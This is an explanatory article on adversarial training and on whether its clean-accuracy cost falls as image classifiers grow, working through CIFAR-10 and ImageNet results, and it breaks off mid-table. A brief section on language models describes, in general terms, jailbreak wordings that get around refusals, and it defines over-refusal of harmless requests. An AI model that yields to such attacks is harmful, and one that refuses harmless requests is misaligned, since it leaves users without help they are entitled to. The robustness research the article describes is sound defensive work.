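# Does the accuracy cost of adversarial robustness shrink as models grow?

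## What does adversarial training cost?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to make the current model fail, and the model learns from the altered versions. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which assign photographs labels such as "cat" or "truck", and versions now exist for language models. A well-known drawback is that the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than it would have after ordinary training.

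It is hard to tell whether that drawback shrinks as models grow. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But larger models also tend to be trained with more data and computation, and either could produce an improvement that looks like an effect of size.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier pick the wrong class. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

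"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm (a rule that turns all the pixel changes into one size). The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8. That is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 4/255 is usual. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. If a classifier with class scores g₁, g₂ and so on correctly assigns image x to class c, then an image z is adversarial when

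$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}$$

where d is the distance in the chosen norm and 𝒟 is the set of valid images.

The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "still looks the same to a person". Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that their best classifier got wrong and showed them to three members of their team and to the language model GPT-4. They counted 727 as invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four gave the right label and no human gave it with confidence. The panel was small, but the result suggests that a score of 100% under attack is not a sensible target at a budget of 8/255.

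### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget ε, and it is hard to interpret unless ε is given. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a WRN-28-10, a WideResNet image classifier with depth 28 and width multiplier 10, on a mixture of budgets. The network classified 94.19% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with no attack, 88.98% at ε = 1/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255.

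Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Nobody can check every altered image within the budget, so the measured figure is only an upper bound, and a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, now the common test, so that results wouldn't depend on which attack researchers chose. It is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two use the model's gradients to increase its loss and set their own step sizes, a third searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses random search and needs only the model's scores. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

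When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. One CIFAR-10 defense had 92.82% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have meant robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 26.93%. A model can keep its clean accuracy simply because it never became very robust, so a small loss is informative only if the model also has high robust accuracy under a strong attack.

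### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the model with weights θ gives little probability to the correct label y of image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a minimum over a maximum:

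$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula picks, for each image, the alteration δ within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer part picks the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. If training could bring that average close to zero, almost no allowed alteration would fool the model.

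Neither half has an exact solution for a neural network, so training alternates between them. For their CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a single step went like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels and add a random change, within the budget, to each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This tells, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
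3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Wherever the total change from the original now exceeds 8, cut it back to 8.
4. Repeat the gradient computation and the move until there have been seven moves.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

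Repeatedly changing the input and cutting the total change back to the allowed size is itself an attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD). The next batch needs a new attack because the model's weights have changed.

Danskin's theorem says that updating the weights on the altered images lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss still fell steadily. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images to check whether it gets near the worst case, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is evidence only about gradient-based attacks, but it has held up fairly well. AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop by the standards of that retest.

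Adversarial training takes more compute than regular training because each step of the attack needs its own pass through the network. With the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for an adversarial training iteration at 9 times that of a regular one.

### TRADES and its weight β

The min-max objective trains on attacked images alone and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack. Some of those images the model gets wrong even without an attack (the natural error). The rest it gets right, but they lie within ε of the boundary where its answer changes (the boundary error). Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

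$$L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the image and p(x) is that output converted to probabilities. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right-hand term is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It penalizes the model when its output for an altered image x′ differs from its output for the original. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ. Some later papers, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use the notation with β and the KL divergence. The divergence term does not involve the label y, so a developer can compute it on unlabeled images.

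Raising β buys robust accuracy with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, at ε = 0.031 (just under 8/255), and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The tradeoff worsens as the weight on the divergence term increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. In the limit, the easiest way to make the divergence term zero is to give every image the same answer, which no attack can change but which is useless. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same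 increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which the TRADES team tentatively attributed to the digits being easier.

### The accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of adversarial training is the clean accuracy of the standard counterpart minus that of the adversarially trained model, in percentage points. The standard counterpart has the same architecture, size, data and recipe, but is trained without adversarial inputs. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a cost of 7.9 points. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under their 20-step attack, where an ordinary network keeps almost none. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found a similar mean gap of 7.59 points across 96 published CIFAR-10 models at the same perturbation budget.

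The accuracy lost to adversarial training can vary for the same network. In the TRADES experiments, a WRN-34-10 reached 95.29% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 88.64% with TRADES at β = 1, and 84.92% at β = 6. The loss was therefore 6.7 or 10.4 points, depending on one setting. Results also vary between teams using the same method. When Zhang and colleagues trained that architecture with the method of Mądry and colleagues, it reached 85.49% clean accuracy, almost two points below the original result. Any effect of model size has to be distinguishable from these differences.

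### The language-model versions

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Attackers then look for wordings that get around the refusal, such as a role-play or a strange string of characters at the end of the prompt. Adversarial training adds such prompts, or disturbances inside the network that imitate them, to the training. Text has no pixel scale and so no natural ε, so evaluators have to limit the attacker in some other way, for instance by how much text they may add or how many attempts they may make.

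The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts on which a model does something it was trained not to do or gives a wrong answer. It is roughly equivalent to robust error, and as with images, a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Language models need two measures in place of clean accuracy. Capability cost is the fall in a model's scores on ordinary tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, after adversarial or safety training. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a badly tuned model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", although the question is about stopping a computer program. A model can keep its exam scores and still refuse more harmless requests, so neither measure can replace the other. A model that refused every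 request would have an attack success rate of zero on harmful prompts, much like the classifier that gives every image the same label.

### Why size might matter, and what "shrinks" can mean

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle. Whether larger models should reduce it depends on its cause, and there may be more than one. Limited capacity is the explanation that most clearly favors large models. A boundary that stays ε away from every image is more complicated than one that merely separates the images, so a small network may have to sacrifice ordinary accuracy to fit it. If the cause is limited data, because robustness takes more examples to learn than ordinary accuracy does, extra parameters may do little until the training set grows too. There may also be a conflict in the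 task itself, if the best clues to the label are ones an attacker can alter within the budget. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that no classifier of any size escapes this conflict in a simple artificial task. Or the training method may waste accuracy that a better one would keep at the same model size. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), a new method gave one model a robust score of 47.3 while losing 4.6 clean points, whereas plain adversarial training reached at most 21.7 and lost up to 10.

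"The cost shrinks" is also ambiguous. It can mean that adversarial training lowers accuracy by fewer points or that it accounts for a smaller share of the model's errors, and the first can happen without the second. The network of Mądry and colleagues got 4.8% of clean images wrong after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training, a net increase of 7.9 points, or about 62% of its final errors. Suppose a larger network scores 97% with ordinary training and 92% with adversarial training. Its cost is smaller, at 5 points, but those points are still about 62% of its 8% error rate. Larger models usually have higher clean accuracy with either kind of training, and as both accuracies approach 100%, the gap in points has to close, even if adversarial training still multiplies the errors by the same factor.

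Adversarially trained models sometimes match or beat their standard counterparts on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as extra training data. As they enlarged the training set, the advantage shrank, and eventually the robust models were less accurate than the standard ones.

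## How can one tell whether the cost shrinks as models grow?

To measure the effect of size, a researcher would train one network design at several sizes, both normally and adversarially at each size. The training images, the perturbation budget and settings such as the learning rate and length of training would stay the same, with training long enough for every network to converge. The adversarially trained networks would also have to reach the same robust accuracy. Otherwise, the researcher would need to train several of them at each size, some tuned for clean accuracy and some for robustness, and compare whole trade-off curves.

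Published results rarely come from an experiment like this. Bunzel notes that papers on robust models almost never report the accuracy of the standard counterpart. Leaving out any of these controls can create a false trend with model size or hide a real one.

### A standard counterpart at each size

Larger networks usually classify clean images better however they are trained, so a rise in a robust model's clean accuracy doesn't mean that its cost has fallen. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 WideResNets of depth 34 with TRADES at β = 6. Clean accuracy rose 8.6 points, from 76.26% at width 1 to 84.90% at width 10. They didn't train the same networks with ordinary training for comparison. If ordinary training had gained the same 8.6 points from the extra width, the cost would not have changed.

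The models compared should also come from one family, and the researcher should say which dimensions grew. *GRAPE* (2026), on training compact robust networks, notes that capacity has several dimensions, including width, depth and how a network divides its channels between stages. It cites earlier work in which models with more parameters were not always more robust, and shrinking the last stage sometimes helped. A trend across unrelated designs could therefore come from differences in design rather than size.

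A fair comparison also keeps the training data fixed, because the accuracy cost can even become a gain depending on the size of the training set, as in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. We learn little about the effect of parameter count from a large model trained on billions of images unless a small model was trained on the same images.

### One recipe may not suit every size

The training recipe can affect accuracy as much as making a model robust does. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, collected published recipes for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, and added their own. Clean accuracy for the same network ranged from 75.3% to 80.4% across recipes. Changing only the random seed, over 100 runs, gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The accuracy gap between a robust and a standard ResNet-50 can therefore look 5 points smaller if the standard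 one was trained with an old recipe.

Using the same recipe for every network does not fully solve this, because a shared recipe can put a larger network at a disadvantage. When Wightman and colleagues trained the larger ResNet-152 with one of their ResNet-50 recipes, it reached 81.8% accuracy. Stronger regularization (settings that discourage a network from memorizing its training images) raised that to 82.4%.

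Whether the cost appears to grow or shrink with model size can depend on the baseline. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalog of pretrained networks, lists many ImageNet models trained with both an old and a new recipe. ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, scores 76.13% with the old recipe and 80.86% with the new one. A version with wider layers and 68.9 million parameters scores 78.47% and 81.60%. The larger network therefore leads by 2.3 points with the old recipe but only 0.7 with the new one. If it led by 1.5 points after adversarial training, its accuracy cost would be higher than the smaller network's when measured against the old baselines and lower when measured against the new ones.

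Adversarial training is at least as sensitive to training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 published CIFAR-10 methods, which trained for anywhere from 30 to 300 passes over the data. A slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

They also found that some training settings affected large and small networks differently. With batches of 128 images, a WRN-34-10 had about 3 points more robust accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 (56.60% against 53.58%, under a 10-step PGD attack). With batches of 512 and the same learning rate, the WRN-34-10 was half a point behind. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size restored a lead of about 2 points. It is probably safest to tune each network size separately for both standard and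 adversarial training, with equal effort in each case, though this takes a lot of compute.

### Equal robustness, or the whole curve

Giving every network the same TRADES weight looks fair, but the same weight has different effects at different sizes. Wu and colleagues trained each of their networks at six weights and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Four of the weights are enough to show the problem:

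| β | Width 5: clean (%) | Width 5: robust (%) | Width 10: clean (%) | Width 10: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.44 | 54.45 | 84.90 | 54.18 |
| 9 | 82.77 | 55.34 | 84.13 | 55.29 |
| 12 | 81.59 | 55.61 | 83.59 | 55.98 |
| 18 | 79.97 | 55.43 | 82.21 | 56.43 |

The apparent benefit of width is 0.5, 1.4 or 2.3 points of clean accuracy, depending on where one compares the networks. At β = 6, the width-10 network has 0.5 points more clean accuracy than the width-5 network, which is less than its variation between runs, and slightly less robust accuracy. At β = 9, the two are about equally robust, and the wider one is 1.4 points better on clean images. The width-5 network is most robust at β = 12. The width-10 network should match that robust accuracy at a β between 9 and 12, where interpolation gives a clean accuracy near 83.9%, 2.3 points above the width-5 network's.

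Wu and colleagues trace this to perturbation stability, the share of images whose classification, right or wrong, no allowed change can alter. At β = 6, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. The β that gave the best robust accuracy rose from 9 at width 1 to 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. Researchers had commonly tuned β on a small network and reused it on large ones, which understates how robust the large ones can be.

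Two networks may also have no robustness level in common across the weights tested. The width-1 network never got above 48.01% robust accuracy at any of the six weights, and the width-10 network never fell below 54.18%. To compare them at equal robustness, someone would have to train the wide network at much smaller weights.

The attack used for matching must also be strong, because a weaker one can miss a loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a training method that stops the training attack early on some images. With one setting, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, while its accuracy under 10-step PGD barely changed, from 53.58% to 53.22%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, its accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04%, so the method had traded some robustness for clean accuracy.

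### When to stop training

Stopping every network after the same short run could penalize larger ones if they need longer to converge. But training an adversarial model to convergence and keeping the final version can lower its robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as the model keeps improving on its training images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, continuing to train a published model lowered it from 37.3% to 14.5%.

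Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with WideResNets of many widths, and at every width robust accuracy fell substantially between its best point and the end of training. The wider networks still did better at both points. Because of the drop, a fair test needs a rule for choosing which saved version, or checkpoint, of each model to compare. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the best checkpoint. This gave a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, almost the same as the 46.7% they got by choosing on the test set itself.

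The choice of checkpoint also affects clean accuracy. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. Choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy for small models and by clean accuracy for large ones, or the reverse, would change the measured cost even if size had no effect.

### Points, error ratios and log-odds

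Even in a perfect experiment, whether the cost shrinks can depend on how it is expressed. In an invented example, adversarial training lowers a small model's clean accuracy from 90% to 80% and a large model's from 98% to 90%. The larger model loses fewer percentage points (8 rather than 10), but its error rate rises fivefold, while the small model's only doubles.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
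| Accuracy lost (points) | 10 | 8 |
| Errors after adversarial training, as a multiple of errors before | 2 | 5 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.81 | 1.69 |

The accuracy cost of robustness shrinks in percentage points, from 10 for the small model to 8 for the large one. But it grows relative to each model's original error rate, because the small model's errors double, from 10% to 20%, while the large model's grow fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

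The log-odds take a little more explaining. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{fall in log-odds} = \ln\frac{a_{\text{std}}}{1-a_{\text{std}}} - \ln\frac{a_{\text{adv}}}{1-a_{\text{adv}}}$$

Here a_std is the clean accuracy of the standard model and a_adv that of the adversarially trained one. The small model's odds of being correct fall from 9 to 4, so its cost is ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81. The large model's fall from 49 to 9, so its cost by this measure is ln 49 − ln 9 = 1.69, roughly double the small model's.

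The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model mostly needs the loss in points, which is the number of extra mistakes per hundred images. Someone asking whether large networks cope better with adversarial training has to allow for the 100% ceiling on accuracy. If adversarial training divided the large model's odds of a correct answer by 2.25, as it did for the small model, its accuracy would fall from 98% to 95.6%, a loss of only 2.4 points. The large model actually lost 8 points, which is less than the small model lost but much more than the ceiling alone would explain.

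The error ratio also has a ceiling. If a standard model already gets 40% of images wrong, adversarial training can't multiply its errors by more than 2.5, so ratios tend to look mild for weak models. Log-odds avoid both ceilings but become very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100%. A rise from 98% to 98.5% changes them by 0.29, while a rise from 80% to 80.5% changes them by 0.03, so a few mislabeled test images could noticeably affect a strong model's result. It is best to report the accuracies themselves, since readers can calculate all three measures from them.

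### VanillaBench

Bunzel's VanillaBench, released in July 2026, tries to supply the missing standard accuracies for existing models. It covers all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, in four tracks with different datasets and budgets. Bunzel compares each model's clean accuracy with several references. Some are the best accuracy, the median and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code leaderboards of standard models, with and without models that used extra training data. Another is the accuracy of the best standard model up to the year the robust model appeared. The reference closest to a true standard counterpart is the published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training.

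Bunzel subtracts the reference from the robust model's accuracy, so the gaps come out negative. With the sign reversed, the mean gaps in points are:

| Track | Models | Mean clean / robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 / 53.44 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 / 76.36 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
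| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 / 32.12 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 / 46.69 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The ℓ2 norm measures the total size of a change to the image, and 0.5 is a fairly weak budget. The gaps are similar whether measured against the top-ten median, the best model of the year or the best model overall. The ten most robust models in each track do better than average but still trail the best standard model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

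The measured cost depends heavily on the reference model. On ImageNet, it is 17.88 points against the best standard model and 8.52 against a standard model with the same architecture, so about half of the larger figure comes from comparing different architectures. The comparison also depends on whether the cost is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. The same-architecture gaps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on ImageNet are similar in points, but adversarial training multiplies errors by roughly 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 on ImageNet.

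These results don't show whether the accuracy cost falls with model size, because Bunzel does not break them down by parameter count. The mean gap to the best standard model of the time narrowed between 2019 and 2024, from 25.0 to 13.7 points on ImageNet and from 12.4 to 8.1 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But developers changed model sizes, training data and methods over those years, so the narrowing can't be attributed to size alone. The collection includes no models from after 2024.

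For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. All 94 are on the CIFAR tracks, and they include some of the largest networks. Bunzel gives WRN-70-16 the 95.34% accuracy of WRN-40-8, a far smaller network, but uses 96.0% for WRN-28-10. Unless WRN-70-16 really is worse than WRN-28-10 after ordinary training, this makes the cost look smaller for the larger model. The borrowed 95.34% also explains the narrowest matched gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is 0.11 points for MixedNUTS, a model that combines a robust classifier with a standard one. Among exact matches, the narrowest gap is 2.18 points.

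On CIFAR-100 the substitution seems to have caused the opposite error. Bunzel puts the most robust model, a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure. The gap would be 5.6 points against Bunzel's own CIFAR-100 baseline for WRN-28-10, which is 80.75%. The 17.47-point average is therefore probably too high. The 13.96 points from the ten exact matches is safer, though ten models is a small sample.

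The ImageNet matches are all exact, but they use PyTorch's old training recipe, and the new one would widen the gap by several points for many architectures. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average is 87.49%. Bunzel suggests training standard versions of the large networks under a single protocol, which would fix most of these problems.

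### An older finding about accuracy and robustness

Su, Zhang and colleagues reported a different trade-off, which is easy to confuse with the accuracy cost. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), they tested 18 ImageNet models that had all gone through ordinary training. For each model they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. More accurate models tended to need smaller changes. They fitted this line for the ℓ∞ norm:

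$$\text{distortion} = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

By this formula, halving a model's error rate lowers the distortion needed to fool it by about 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The formula gives a distortion of about 0.038 for AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% accuracy, and about 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7% accuracy.

This is a loss of robustness as standard models improve, whereas the accuracy cost is the accuracy a model loses when it gets adversarial training. The 18 models had no defense, and the attacks succeeded nearly every time. The models could have become steadily easier to fool while the accuracy cost of adversarial training rose, fell or stayed the same.

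The fitted line also needs some caution because Su and colleagues fitted it to six models on the frontier, those that no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness. Among such models, higher accuracy comes with lower robustness by definition, so only the shape of the curve is informative. Model size explained little of the variation in robustness. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust, and a MobileNet with 1.4 million was among the most vulnerable, but models in the same family had similar robustness whatever their size. Within three of the families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm.

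*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a clearer benefit of size across newer vision models, with the average attack success rate falling by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random noise, masks, added objects, image corruptions and artistic renditions. Unlike PGD, none of these searches for a model's worst case.

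## Do larger networks lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only size changes?

Mądry and colleagues enlarged a network while using the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and trained each size both normally and adversarially, so their results directly show how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. Later teams tested many more sizes but usually skipped normal training, so calculating the loss from their results requires a baseline from another source.

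### Networks too small to learn under attack

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image with small learned filters) of 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. They kept doubling these numbers until they reached 16 times the starting values, and trained each size on ordinary images and on images attacked with PGD. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

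When trained on attacked images, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could turn a network of the same size into an accurate classifier. This happened because the min-max objective minimizes worst-case loss. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, under any attack, while a small network that classifies clean digits well but fails under attack can have a much higher worst-case loss. It is unclear whether a robust network of that size exists and training failed to find it, or whether the constant answer was the best available.

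At 16 times the starting size, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training had almost disappeared. The network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly after ordinary training and 98.8% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest PGD attack. MNIST is an easy dataset, however, and results on photographs are less favorable.

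### A CIFAR-10 network at two widths

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with a version whose layers had 10 times as many filters. That means roughly 100 times as many parameters, because each layer's weights connect every input channel to every output channel. The budget was 8/255. The accuracies in this table are theirs, and the three measures of cost follow from them:

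| | Simple network | 10 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Robust accuracy under PGD, adversarial training (%) | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Errors after adversarial training, as a multiple of errors before | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.19 | 1.06 |

The wider network lost less accuracy on all three measures. Its loss was 40% smaller in percentage points, 11% smaller in log-odds and 6% smaller as a ratio of errors. Most of the difference in points comes from the 100% ceiling on accuracy. If adversarial training had divided both networks' odds of a correct answer by the same factor (3.3), the wide network's clean accuracy would have been about 85.8%, a loss of 9.4 points. It would still have lost about 3.9 points less than the simple network, compared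 with the actual difference of 5.4 points.

The other 1.5 points are close to the noise level. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained one robust CIFAR-10 network ten times and found that its clean accuracy varied by about ±1.2 points. But the wider network was also 2.1 points more robust, so a comparison at equal robustness would probably favor it by more.

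The training losses are better evidence that the simple network was large enough to fit the original images but too small to fit attacked versions of them. After ordinary training, the two networks had almost the same loss on their training images, 0.0036 and 0.0037. After adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.022 for the wide one, which means that they typically gave the correct label probabilities of about 33% and 98%, respectively.

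The wide network nearly fitted the attacked training images but classified only 45.8% of the attacked test images correctly. A larger network could fit the training set only slightly better, so any further benefit would have to come from better generalization to new images.

### Why the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy does not measure the cost

An earlier experiment has a design well suited to the question, though it used ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without. Clean accuracy rose with size in all their experiments, but more slowly for the larger networks.

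They could have subtracted one clean accuracy from the other at each size. Instead they plotted a measure of robustness, the ratio of a network's accuracy on attacked images to its own accuracy on clean ones. For an adversarially trained network with robust accuracy a_rob and clean accuracy a_adv, that is:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{rob}}}{a_{\text{adv}}}$$

The ratio leaves out the standard network's accuracy, which is needed to calculate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. A network could lose 10 points of clean accuracy to adversarial training and still have a ratio near 1 if attacks barely lowered its accuracy further.

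For the adversarially trained networks, the ratio under one-step attacks, which change the image once using a single gradient, rose consistently with size and came close to 1 at twice the normal number of filters. Under iterative attacks such as PGD, which take many small steps, the ratio also tended to rise with size, with exceptions, but it never came near 1. Networks without adversarial training were most robust at an intermediate size.

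The ratio of attacked to clean accuracy can improve while clean accuracy gets worse. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network against a one-step attack that pushes images toward the label the network gives the lowest probability. It scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones at a budget of 8/255, a ratio of 0.95. They trained another against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that uses the true label. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 76.6%, but it scored 88.7% on images attacked with FGSM, a ratio of 1.16. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM changes images so predictably that the network can learn to recognize the label from the change itself.

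Kurakin and colleagues reported clean accuracy with and without adversarial training for two networks of different depth. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points for Inception v3 (78.4% to 77.6%) and by 0.6 points for a version with two extra blocks of layers (78.7% to 78.1%). They concluded that a larger model slightly reduces the loss. The 0.2-point difference is weak support for that, since each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.2 points on 50,000 test images.

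Both accuracy losses are also small because the training added little robustness. Under an iterative attack at 4/255, the adversarially trained Inception v3 classified 7.5% of images correctly, compared with 5.5% for the standard one. When Kurakin and colleagues used iterative attacks in training, clean accuracy fell significantly and the network gained no robustness. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues then showed on CIFAR-10 that training against an iterative attack works, and that training against a one-step attack can fail completely. Their wide network trained with FGSM scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

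### Width and perturbation stability

Wu and colleagues challenged the belief that wider networks are simply more robust, because perturbation stability fell as width grew in their experiments. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network's answer is both correct and stable, meaning that no allowed change alters it:

$$\text{robust} = \text{correct} \cap \text{stable}$$

Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, which together determine robust accuracy. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and it loses some stability as it learns to tell images apart. A wider network separates clean images better, which raises its clean accuracy, but attacks change its answers more easily.

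Some stable answers are wrong, however. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images on which a network is stable but wrong. The table does this for TRADES at weight 6 and for the method of Mądry and colleagues, which the paper treats as a weight of 1 on a similar penalty:

| Training | Width | Clean (%) | Stable and correct (%) | Stable but wrong (%) | Share of correct answers that are stable (%) |
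|---|---|---|---|---|---|
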